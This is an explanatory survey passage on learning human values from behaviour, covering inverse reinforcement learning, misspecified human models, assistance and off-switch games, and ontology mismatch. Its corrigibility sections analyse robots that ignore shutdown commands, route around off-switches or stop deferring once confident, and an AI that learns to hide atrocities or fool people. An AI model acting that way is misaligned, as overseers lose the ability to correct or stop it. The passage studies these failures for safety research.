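Later work removed the technical obstacle. Schwarzer and colleagues trained a network to infer rewards without a planner. On the same grids, it came close to the maximum for every type and always matched or beat the older method. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that always reached for the wrong place, in the most extreme case the mirror image of its goal. Because the training examples included the correct goals, the network could learn to undo the reversal.

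This makes the labels more important. To train such a network on dieters, someone would have to label each slice of cake as a treat or a lapse. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) has the same need in its study of drivers who fail to notice some obstacles. In one simple scene, adding extra rewards to a model with unlimited attention couldn't reproduce the driver's behaviour, so data can sometimes show that an assumed planner is wrong. But the test assumed that the true reward was known, including a penalty for hitting cones and parked cars.

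### Why better prediction isn't enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already explained in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) why a model can predict a person's behaviour well while the reward it infers is useless. His "easy" problem assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thought nobody knew how to do this in general.

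Christiano argues that if an AI only has to match a human expert, it can copy her, and a more accurate model of her is always better. To do better than she does, it must depart from her behaviour somewhere, and a perfect model of her behaviour isn't enough to determine where. For that, the AI needs a model of her mistakes, which separates the parts of her behaviour to drop from the parts to keep. Christiano therefore calls this model "the main affair". The usual way to train a model is to reward accurate predictions, but this can't teach it to distinguish mistakes from preferences, because a good predictor reproduces both.

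He doubted that anyone could write the model of mistakes by hand either. Human decisions come from a messy mix of processes shaped by evolution, and a principled answer to the question of what the brain optimises would probably be something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their values. He thought cognitive scientists were more likely to find that the question was badly posed than to answer it.

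Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to bring good predictions of human behaviour, and to a large extent it has. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* introduced Centaur, a language model trained further on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology tasks. Centaur predicted behaviour better than models that psychologists had designed for the individual tasks. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that this leads towards a unified model of behaviour with no cognition in it. Whether or not he is right, even a perfect prediction from Centaur that the dieter will eat the cake would not determine whether the robot should buy it.

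Some newer systems produce theories that people can read. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes one called GeCCo, in which a language model writes models of human decision-making as computer code. These models perform as well as Centaur or better. Such code might contain a line for impatience, but a person reading it would still have to judge whether that line describes a bias or a preference.

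### What speech and agreement supply

The natural reply to Christiano is that we don't have to infer values from behaviour alone. The woman can tell the robot about her diet, and most people who hear the story will understand it in much the same way.

Christiano's complete table of a person's behaviour already includes everything she would say, so her speech helps only if we also have a rule for interpreting it. The rule is that what she says she wants, when she is calm and has no reason to mislead, counts for more than what she does when food is in front of her. This is a normative assumption, but it is far weaker than a full theory of human error, and nearly everyone accepts it. Adopting it improves on the degenerate explanations, all of which ignore it.

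Language also contains much common sense about which explanations are worth considering. Suppose the woman picks fruit in a red bowl over cake on a blue plate. According to *From Weights to Words* (2026), the standard preference model treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible reason for the choice, so the colour of the bowl is initially as likely an explanation as the diet. The paper proposes putting a model's inferences into ordinary sentences that people can check and edit, so that the woman could delete "likes red bowls" herself.

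Large language models are trained on many such explanations, so they might supply the shared judgements that Armstrong and Mindermann wanted to use. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 47 choices between groups of sweets. The models ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. The correlation was 0.87 when the items were electric shocks to avoid.

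The same models were much worse at predicting what people do. Across nearly 10,000 choices between gambles, GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the higher average payoff, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers came closer to what the humans had chosen. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds a related tendency in newer reasoning models, which maximise expected gains in their own choices unless told otherwise.

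Liu and colleagues explain both results by pointing out that people, too, expect others to be more rational than they are. A language model can therefore agree with us about what someone wants and share our mistake about how she chooses. The experiments show that agreement with human judges is a poor test of whether the judges are right. Nobody in them was resisting a temptation, so we can't tell from them how a model would interpret the cake example.

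Speech and agreement probably supply most of what a household robot needs. Christiano concedes that simple error models work in narrow areas such as driving from one place to another. He worries about tasks such as designing a city or running a company, where an AI might see consequences that no human adviser has thought of. People have no settled opinions about such plans that the AI could ask for, and their habits of interpreting one another developed for much smaller decisions.

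### Who decides when people differ

The designer usually decides which of the woman's acts to treat as errors, often without noticing, for example by setting β to a fixed number or choosing hyperbolic discounting over exponential.

Letting her choose the assumption would be more respectful, but her answer depends on when the robot asks. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that correcting such inconsistencies may be a proper role for an adviser with a duty to act in someone's interests. The adviser would still need a reason to favour her Monday preference over her Friday one, and a request made in advance is a good reason. If she asks on Monday for a house without cake, she is doing what Beth did with the long route, and she shows that she foresaw the temptation and chose against it. Without such a request, the robot is guessing which preference should override the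 other.

Other people's opinions about what someone wants also rest on assumptions. A woman's doctor may see her eating as a lapse, while her grandmother sees a healthy appetite. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any division of behaviour into wants and mistakes carries information about the person who made it, including their culture, their personality and even how they were asked.

Pooling many opinions doesn't remove the difficulty. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that the reward models used to train language models rest on an implicit assumption that everyone has the same preferences. Suppose three people judge what a helper should bring a dieter at a party. From best to worst, the first ranks the options cake, fruit, nothing; the second ranks them fruit, nothing, cake; and the third ranks them nothing, cake, fruit.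 Two of the three prefer cake to fruit, two prefer fruit to nothing, and two prefer nothing to cake, a cycle known as Condorcet's paradox. Giving each option a single score can't reproduce these majorities, because cake would have to score higher than itself.

A comment on Christiano's essay suggests that in unclear cases the robot should fall back on protecting the person's ability to act for herself, even if she ends up less satisfied. The robot would neither buy the cake nor hide it, and would take her to the shop if she asked. This is also a normative assumption, since it ranks her control above her satisfaction. It is a good assumption for a slice of cake, because she can overrule the robot at any time. It helps much less with a choice she can't undo, or one the robot has to make before she can answer.

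## What happens when the human model is wrong

A robot that takes the dieter to the shop when she asks protects her only if it also listens when she objects. Designers of assistance games hope to make it listen by leaving it unsure what she wants, which gives it a reason to ask. But its uncertainty covers only the possibilities its designer gave it.

Suppose a woman drinks coffee on cold mornings and tea on warm ones. Her robot assumes that she always values coffee at 2 and tea at 1, or always the reverse, and that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. It starts with even odds. Each coffee she drinks multiplies the odds that she prefers coffee by e, about 2.7, and each tea divides them by e. After 100 mornings, 60 of them cold, the odds are e²⁰ to 1, or roughly 485 million to 1. The robot now makes coffee every day, which is the wrong drink on four mornings in ten.

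If the robot had given "it depends on the weather" a starting probability of one in a million, the same 100 mornings would have made it almost certain of the truth. But Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so one that starts at zero stays at zero. A model is *misspecified* when its assumptions exclude or distort the truth, so that more data need not correct it. An uncertain robot can expect to improve as it learns if the truth is among its candidates, but a misspecified robot can become just as confident while being wrong. Its confidence gives no sign of the error, because Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another. The coffee-lover theory predicts about 73 coffees in 100 mornings, a poor match for the 60 observed, but the robot favors it because the tea-lover theory predicts 27, which is even further off.

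### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which this kind of confidence leads to a large loss. A robot can take a risky action or a safe one. The reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The safe action is worth 1 to the human either way, and the risky one is worth 2 − 52θ. But in 10% of cases, the robot's code has a plus sign instead of the minus sign.

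| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true reward | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty robot calculates it | 2 | 54 |

The human knows θ and recommends an action. The robot treats her recommendation as evidence about θ, assuming that she picks the best action at least 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random. This works well for a robot with the correct formula. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is better under both values of θ, so nothing she tells it about θ can change its choice. If she recommends the safe action, it concludes that she picked at random.

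The fault does harm when θ is 1. These harmful cases make up 5% of the total, and each gives her a reward of −50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, her expected reward is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05, so she would do better not to use the robot.

Carey then adds a step, after the robot has set out on the risky course, when the human can tell it to shut down for a reward of 0. This doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and so ignores her. It is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but it treats its mistaken formula as certain.

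A hard-coded stop helps. Suppose the robot always shuts down on command, whatever it calculates. The human recommends the safe action. A working robot takes it, and she gets 1. A faulty robot starts the risky action, she stops it, and she gets 0. If the robot works with probability 0.9, her average payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This protection depends on one small piece of code, which engineers can check far more easily than a whole prior and reward function.

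The protection disappears again if the robot can avoid the point where the command works. A faulty robot that knows about this point will take a detour around it because it expects more reward that way. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward makes a working robot shut down too, so nothing gets done. A reward equal to whatever the robot would otherwise have received works if the detour lowers the robot's total reward. It fails if the detour increases that total even slightly, for example because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

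Carey chose these numbers to make the point, and a robot that allowed for a possible sign error would behave differently. He replies that a designer would have to allow for every error that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. He also discusses a proposal to have the robot obey for a trial period and compare the orders it gets with the ones its model predicts. That should catch this fault, because the human would seem to make mistakes repeatedly. But a robot protected against some errors can still ignore a shutdown command because of errors it isn't protected against.

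### Which errors a model can tolerate

Most human models will be wrong in subtler ways than a flipped sign, so a designer needs to know how much damage a small error can do. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem with two functions. The robot's human model f turns a reward function into the behaviour the robot expects. The function g turns it into the behaviour people really show. A robot that watches someone with true reward R\* for long enough settles on a reward R_h for which

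$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

If f and g differ, the model is misspecified. The model is robust to this error if R_h is always close enough to R\*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of "close enough". Under one, the two rewards must have the same best policies, and under the other, they must rank all policies in the same order.

| What the robot assumes | What it is sure to get right | Errors it can tolerate |
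|---|---|---|
| people always take a best action | nothing, once the model is wrong | none |
| Boltzmann rationality | the best policies | any, if people's most frequent action is always the best one |
| Boltzmann rationality | the ranking of all policies | a wrong β, and nothing else |
| noise that people allow for when they plan | the ranking of all policies | a wrong amount of noise, and nothing else |

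The second row is encouraging because people needn't follow the Boltzmann formula, as long as they choose the best option more often than any other. But the habitual coffee-drinker who would enjoy tea more doesn't meet even this condition, and neither does anyone else whose mistakes are habits.

A wrong β does little harm because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also considers people who are slightly mistaken about the goal of a task. If a single reward close to the true one explains what they do in every environment, a robot using the reward it learned from them does about as well in new environments as they do.

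### A discount factor that is almost right

Every guarantee in the table also requires the robot to know the person's discount factor and how the environment works. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount factor can still lead to a badly wrong reward, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023. The paper measures the distance between two rewards from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. At 0.5, the two rewards are almost unrelated. For nearly every human model in use, any error in the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one. The same holds for errors about how the environment responds to actions.

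The woman who prefers her kitchen to her study shows how this can happen. Each hour she starts in the kitchen is worth 1, and her discount factor is 0.9. The robot assumes 0.91. This is one of the rewards it might infer:

| What she does | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| stays in the kitchen | 1 | 1 |
| walks from the kitchen to the study | 1 | 137.5 |
| stays in the study | 0 | −13.5 |
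| walks from the study to the kitchen | 0 | −150 |

With a discount factor of 0.91, the large bonus for entering the study and the later penalties for being there almost cancel. Moving to the study for good is worth 1 and staying in the kitchen is worth 11.1, so the inferred reward fits her staying in the kitchen. At her real discount factor of 0.9, the later penalties count for less, so moving to the study is worth 16 and staying in the kitchen 10. If someone corrected the robot's discount factor after it had learned this reward, the robot would help her move to the study, where her true payoff is 1 instead of 10. A robot that had used 0.9 from the start would have rejected the reward, because a person with that reward and discount factor would have left the kitchen.

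This inferred reward is bizarre, and a robot that preferred simple rewards would not choose it. Skalse and Abate accept that their results describe the worst case, and that ruling out such rewards in advance might avoid some of these results. The designer would then have to be sure that she hadn't ruled out the true reward.

They also proved that small errors in the observed behaviour itself can reverse the robot's conclusion. The theorem covers any human model in which a small change in the reward produces a small change in behaviour, which includes the Boltzmann model. Suppose a woman values coffee 0.01 more than tea. With β = 1 she chooses coffee 50.25% of the time, and with the opposite preference she would choose it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to make the robot infer the opposite preference. Here the mistake lowers her payoff by only 0.01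 a day. The loss could be larger if she chose almost at random for another reason, such as not understanding the options, because she could then have a strong preference despite a near-even split.

### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also show how badly inference can fail. When actions can vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel, they can construct, for any set of observations, a hypothetical person who differs from the robot's model by as little as they like but leads the robot to infer a wildly wrong reward. This person departs from the model only at the exact actions the robot observed. A driver, for example, would have to be very likely to turn the wheel by 10.00 degrees but no more likely than the model predicts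 to turn it by 10.01.

Real biases are smoother than this. Hong and colleagues assume that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, so that it has a single peak and falls away from it at some minimum rate c. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding can never make her switch to vanilla. The robot's average error then has a limit:

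$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here θ̃ is the inferred parameter, θ\* is the true one, and D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's real behaviour, averaged over the situations she encounters. Halving D halves the limit, so work on better human models is worthwhile.

They tested this on small grids where a simulated person could walk past lava to a goal of unknown value or take a nearer prize worth 1. Some of the simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. In a second set of tests, the robot watched a simulated pilot land a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander and had to infer where the landing pad was. One pilot was still learning to fly, which is a useful case because *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier human models generally assume a policy that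 doesn't change over time.

Finally, Hong and colleagues recorded ten real players and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the robot a series of human models, from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation of the real players. In all these tests, the inferred reward improved as the model came closer to the person's behaviour, and no small error in the model caused a very large error in the inferred reward.

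Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward parameters, which can be small even when the rewards rank policies in opposite ways. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best and don't establish whether real people meet the concavity condition. Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limits and give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

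The two sets of results are compatible. In each experiment, the robot had to find one number, such as the position of the landing pad, and strange rewards like the one that sends the woman to her study were not among the candidates. A designer who can narrow the question this far doesn't need to worry much about small errors in the human model, but a household robot that has to learn everything a person cares about can't rely on that protection.

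Some errors in the model also matter much more than others. In random environments and a driving simulation, *Human irrationality* found that assuming Boltzmann rationality greatly harmed inference when people were biased in some other way. But a model with the right kind of bias was often good enough, even if it got the strength of the bias wrong. For short-sighted people, a model with the wrong form of short-sightedness still did much better than the Boltzmann model.

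### When a better prediction gives a worse answer

Milli and Dragan then asked why their pedagogic robot, which expects people to teach it, did no better than the literal one even with people who were teaching. In the experiment, people walked across a grid to a goal worth 10 points, over tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points, so the robot had eight possible rewards to choose from. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people playing only for themselves, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of those given a bonus for teaching, which partly explains why the pedagogic robot did no better.

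Milli and Dragan then simulated a group in which 30% of the supposed teachers were just playing. The pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This drop doesn't explain the result with real people, because a pedagogic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. The real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

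A human model that fits people better may not improve the robot's guesses about the reward. Milli and Dragan tried a mixture of the literal and teaching models, which predicted the teachers' moves far better than either model alone, but the robot's guesses were no more accurate. The following example, adapted from a small numerical one of theirs, shows how this can happen. Of nine cooks, three want a sandwich and six want soup. Two of the sandwich cooks start with cheese and one with bread. Four of the soup cooks start with tomatoes and two with bread. The robot starts by treating the two meals as equally likely.

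| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich cooks who start with bread | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Soup cooks who start with bread | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Belief in soup after seeing bread | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Model A describes the cooks exactly and Model B is wrong about the soup cooks, but the robot with Model B has the better belief, because two of the three cooks who start with bread want soup. Model B's error happens to make up for an error in the robot's prior, which gave soup and a sandwich even odds although soup is twice as common. With the right prior, Model A would also have led the robot to a probability of 2/3 for soup. An engineer who improves the human model and leaves the prior alone can therefore make the robot worse.

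### Options the person never had

A robot also has to guess what a person could have done instead. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper bag with more peanuts, but its packaging is dull and she doesn't notice it. A robot that assumes she saw both bags concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

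Freedman and colleagues call the options a person really chooses from her *choice set*. They simulated people demonstrating a route across a grid with lava and a goal. Each person showed the best route in her choice set, and the robot interpreted it using a mistaken set. They ran 24 trials for each kind of mistake. Regret here compares the robot with one that knew the correct choice set, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

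| The robot's set, compared with the person's | Could the person choose the best route in either set? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| smaller | yes | 0.04 |
| larger | yes | −0.04 |
| partly different | yes | −0.001 |
| larger | no | 0.228 |
| partly different | no | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the typical mistake did no harm. The top two rows have opposite figures because swapping the person's set with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain whenever she would choose the same route from either set. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

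The average in the bottom row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst almost 25. In one example, a person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and she chose the slightly better one. The robot's set contained this route and several shorter ones with less lava. She seemed to have chosen the worst route available, so the robot concluded that she liked long routes and lava.

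Freedman and colleagues also tested a more natural mistake. People may assume that a route must end at the goal, while the robot treats the goal as one feature of the grid. The robot then infers that the person considered and rejected a route that avoids the lava by never reaching the goal. The regret in this case was 0.666.

They suggest giving the robot a large choice set, so that the set rarely leaves out options the person was choosing between. This lowers the risk of the worst errors, but it wouldn't help the shopper, whose robot went wrong by including a bag she hadn't seen. If a person does something that isn't in the robot's set, the robot can easily tell that its model is wrong and fall back on something safe.

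### Fully updated deference

All these errors would matter less if the person could always step in, and in the off-switch game an uncertain robot lets her do so. The best-known argument that this protection is temporary is called *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

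On this argument, the robot defers because the human knows something about the reward that it doesn't. The robot can learn this by watching her. Once it has learned all it can, no evidence will remove its remaining doubt, so it does whatever is best on average. From then on it acts as if it had a fixed reward, and it learns nothing new from her objections. A robot that foresees this may resist being switched off even before then, so that it can finish learning and act on the result.

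The earlier off-switch example shows the change in numbers. An action is worth 10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the human decides wrongly a fraction e of the time. Going ahead is worth 20p − 10 and waiting for her is worth 10p − 10e, so waiting is better only if

$$e < 1 - p$$

The robot defers to the human only while she is less likely to be wrong than it is. With p at 0.99 instead of the earlier 0.6, it overrules anyone who is wrong more than 1% of the time. A robot as confident as the one that makes coffee every day would almost never defer. This is reasonable if the robot's model is right, because its choice is then more likely to be correct than hers, but the robot overrules her just as readily when its model is wrong.

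A robot would have no reason to defer to humans if its designer tried to keep it uncertain about the reward by making it believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about it. Astral Codex Ten illustrates a version of the problem with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour when it should be uncertain about whether people want the paperclips at all.

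Rohin Shah, who led the experiments on learning people's biases from data, accepts much of this reasoning but doesn't think it counts against assistance games. Good parents don't oblige a raging toddler who wishes them dead, and an assistant that really knows what people want may likewise be right to stay on. In his view, a fixed reward seems dangerous only because we expect it to be the wrong one, and a well-specified assistant would take great care to get the reward right. If it had a billion years to act, it would be worth spending a thousand of them to learn one more fact about human values, provided that fact had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the result.

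This reply depends on the words "well-specified". Shah concedes that assistance games may have very narrow safety margins, because a slightly wrong model of how people behave might produce a slightly wrong reward, which might be enough to cause a catastrophe. But he doubts that the worst errors are easy to make, because there is an enormous amount of evidence that people don't want to be murdered. Much of that evidence is in what people say, so a robot that learned only from their actions would have less of it.

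Shah is probably right about murder, but confidence is harder to justify on less obvious matters, where people say little and their habits are a poor guide to what they want. Christiano takes the argument to show that uncertainty about the reward can't replace a learning procedure that would reach the right answer with unlimited data. On that reading, deference gives people more time, and its value depends on how they use it.

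### What the deference result needs

Even a robot with the right model of the human may not defer outside the original game. In 2022, Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave examined three assumptions behind the result: the game lasts one round, the human is rational, and asking her doesn't lower the payoff.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, one action is worth −1 and another is worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to switch off. In a one-round game it should obey, but with 100 rounds it does better to do nothing for a moment and then propose the other action, which it could take for the rest of the game. Freedman and Gleave remedy this by letting the human answer "wait" as well as "switch off". If she still says "switch off", the robot can infer that she has nothing better for it to do.

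But a robot in a longer game will propose longer plans, and people make more mistakes in judging those, which gives it more reason to overrule her. It could ask about one small step at a time, which is easy to judge, but then it would need her permission to pick up each mug and rinse each plate. If her time is worth anything, the best robot will sometimes act without asking. Freedman and Gleave think a robot that asks only when it is really unsure may be safe enough, and much more useful than one that always asks.

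*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, drops another assumption, that the human knows everything the robot knows. In the paper's example, a woman asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that suits one version or the other, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which.

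| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the woman's best policy is to refuse when she has version 1.0 and agree when she has version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore serves her best by sometimes not giving her the chance to stop it, even though nothing is misspecified, she is perfectly rational, and the two share one payoff.

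Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer to the human if she has all the relevant information that the assistant has. They also proved that in some games, giving her a little more information makes the assistant defer less. Extra information never lowers the payoff that the human and the assistant can reach together.

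## Values about things that exist in the human's picture of the world

In the file-deletion game, the woman and her assistant know different facts, but both describe their situation in terms of files and two versions of an operating system. The original assistance game also assumes shared terms. Its reward is R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where the state s comes from one set S that both players use. The robot doesn't know θ, but it knows what kinds of things θ is about.

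A real person and a real robot each have their own model of the world. Hers contains friends, illnesses and promises. The robot's may consist of millions of numbers learned from camera images. Her reward function takes its inputs from her model, so the robot can use it only with a map φ that turns states of the robot's model into states of hers. Leaving out the actions, the robot would value a state s of its own model at

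$$\tilde{R}(s) = R(\varphi(s);\theta)$$

The assistance game does not supply φ, so a robot could know θ exactly and still be unable to tell which of two outcomes the human prefers. Researchers call the kinds of things a model contains its *ontology*, and they call this difficulty ontology mismatch.

### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) called this the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI. It assumes that people care about how things actually are, not just about their own estimates. Suppose a man's sister went missing ten years ago. He wants her to be alive and happy, though he may never find out whether she is. Convincing him that she is would not give him what he wants.

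The next premise is that people's values depend on things they infer. The man cares about his sister, but his eyes and ears receive only light and sound. She is a latent variable in his model of the world, meaning something he infers but never observes directly. Trees and cars are latent variables too. More data of the same kind may not reveal the state of a latent variable, since a happy smile and a forced one can look identical. A complete physical description wouldn't be the right input to his values either, because he doesn't care about molecules as such, and people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

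Finally, the things in a person's model may match nothing in the robot's model or in the world. If the man values the happiness of his ancestors' ghosts and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what it would mean for him to get what he wants. Improving the robot's model doesn't resolve this, because the designer can't choose the man's model.

Together, these premises mean that the robot may predict badly if it uses the man's model, but the things he values may not appear in its own.

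Wentworth makes the problem precise with an idealised human who has no biases. She has a causal model, a network of variables X with arrows showing which ones influence which, and she picks the action A that maximises her expected utility:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(X) \mid do(A)\big]$$

The notation do(A) means that she works out what would follow from making A happen. Most of the variables in X are latent. The *pointers problem* is to find which functions of which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to her latent variables, if any do, and to explain what "correspond" means. It has this name because the variables seem to her to point to real things.

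The human is perfectly rational, so the no-free-lunch theorem isn't the obstacle here. The problem would remain even if the robot had the correct function u.

### Atrocities that stay out of the pictures

In Wentworth's opening example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks the person to rank them. In some of these worlds, a mass killing is happening in a country that rarely makes the news.

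An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. The killing would count as −100 for the woman looking at the pictures. One plan prevents it but loses her 10 in other things she values. Another plan lets it happen and keeps journalists away, which loses her 1 and leaves a 5% chance that she notices a mass grave in a picture.

| Plan | Average score she gives | Actual value to her |
|---|---|---|
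| prevent the killing | −10 | −10 |
| keep it out of the news | −1 − 0.05 × 100 = −6 | −101 |

A robot that learns from her scores will conclude that she prefers killings nobody reports. Wentworth points out that the obvious diagnosis, that the robot has learned her estimate of u instead of u itself, assumes that u has a real value from which her estimate can differ. That is easy to accept for a killing, because people either died or they didn't. If she had been scoring the happiness of ghosts, there would be no real value to enter in the right-hand column.

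The AI could describe its possible actions instead and ask her to rank those. She would then have to work out the consequences herself, using a model that may be wrong. Her model might not include some actions at all, just as a medieval farmer had no concept of genetic engineering.

### People she will never meet

The woman may also care about a stranger in Mumbai whom nothing she does will affect. A rational agent can care about him without ever thinking about him. If her utility is a sum with one term for each person, and her options affect only her neighbour, she can compare them using only the neighbour's term. Wentworth describes a model of the world used this way as lazy, because the agent works out its details only when a decision depends on them.

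A robot therefore can't learn anything from her choices about how much the stranger matters to her. This matters when the robot can affect more people than she can. Suppose it could arrange a deal that raises her family's happiness by 5 and lowers the happiness of each of 1,000 strangers by 1. Giving each stranger a weight of 0.01 and giving them no weight both fit everything she has ever done, but the deal is worth 5 − 10 = −5 to her in the first case and 5 in the second.

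The strangers exist, and the robot's model may well include them, so asking her how much they matter would be a good start. It's harder to see what the robot should ask about when the variable has no counterpart.

### An illness with no variable of its own

Wentworth took the name "pointers" from essays by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, who gives an example that falls between strangers and ghosts. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes symptoms such as low mood, poor sleep and tiredness, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Someone who sleeps badly gets tired, stops seeing friends, feels low and then sleeps worse. Demski imagines people who want to eliminate depression but can't hold all these interactions in their heads, and an AI whose model contains all the interactions but no variable for depression.

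The hidden condition is a useful shortcut whether or not it exists. With five symptoms that are each present or absent, it takes 31 numbers to describe how often every combination occurs. A model with one yes-or-no hidden cause takes 11, one for how common the condition is and ten for how likely each symptom is with and without it. In a passage quoted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), the statistician Brian Everitt complained that researchers tend to name such hidden factors and then treat them as real things. He still thought these latent variables could be extremely helpful.

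The two models can predict the same symptoms occurring together but different effects of treatment. In the human's model, a hidden illness causes the symptoms, so a sleeping pill removes one symptom and leaves the illness untouched. In the AI's model, better sleep may relieve the tiredness and then the low mood. An AI that adopted the human's model would pass up a treatment that works.

If the AI keeps its own model, it has to decide what counts as a cure for depression. It could count someone as cured when fewer than three symptoms remain, or when their total severity falls below some level. A treatment that removes four mild symptoms but leaves a severe low mood could be a cure by the first standard but not the second. The AI could also aim to make people believe that depression is gone, but then it would succeed if it fooled them.

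### Translating a goal into a new model

A similar problem arises when an agent replaces its own model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. This is an *ontological crisis*, in which an agent's new model leaves its old goal without a clear meaning. Defining the goal by the agent's sensory inputs would avoid the crisis, since these don't change with the model, but de Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world outside the agent.

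He proposes translating the goal. For each state s of the new model, a map φ gives the probability that s corresponds to each state o of the old one, and the agent averages the old utilities:

$$U_{new}(s) = \sum_{o} \varphi(o \mid s)\,U_{old}(o)$$

The agent chooses φ together with a second map that leads back to the new model. It picks the pair with which each model most accurately predicts the other's observations and changes of state.

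De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of his program matched the new squares to the old ones like this:

| New square | Old square it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
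| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent goes to the new right end, as one would hope. If its goal had been the third of the four old squares, the new squares would have utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, and it would go to the fourth. The designer would want this if she had meant the square next to the right end, but not if she had meant the square two steps from the left end. These were the same square in the old model, so she had no reason to say which she meant.

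De Blanc's map also always gives an answer. The probabilities for each new state add up to one, so the map would translate a world without ghosts into a mixture of worlds with happy ghosts and worlds with unhappy ones. Demski objects that a robot should fail gracefully when no good translation exists, instead of using the best one available. Wentworth agrees that some concepts have no counterpart, and would have the translation return an error in those cases, which he expects to be fairly rare. De Blanc presents his method as an ad hoc first attempt that would take too much computation for large models.

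### Letting the human judge the model

Demski imagines a woman who explains honesty, hard work and even not murdering relatives by what her ancestors' ghosts would want. If she cared only about the ghosts' happiness, it may seem that a robot could turn to other things, since it can't make ghosts happy or sad if there are none. But she also uses ghosts to explain how she treats living people. One could answer that a robot with a good model of her could predict how she would react to learning that there are no ghosts, and act on that prediction. Most of her motives might not depend on ghosts anyway, whatever she tells people, in which case she would go on protecting her family.

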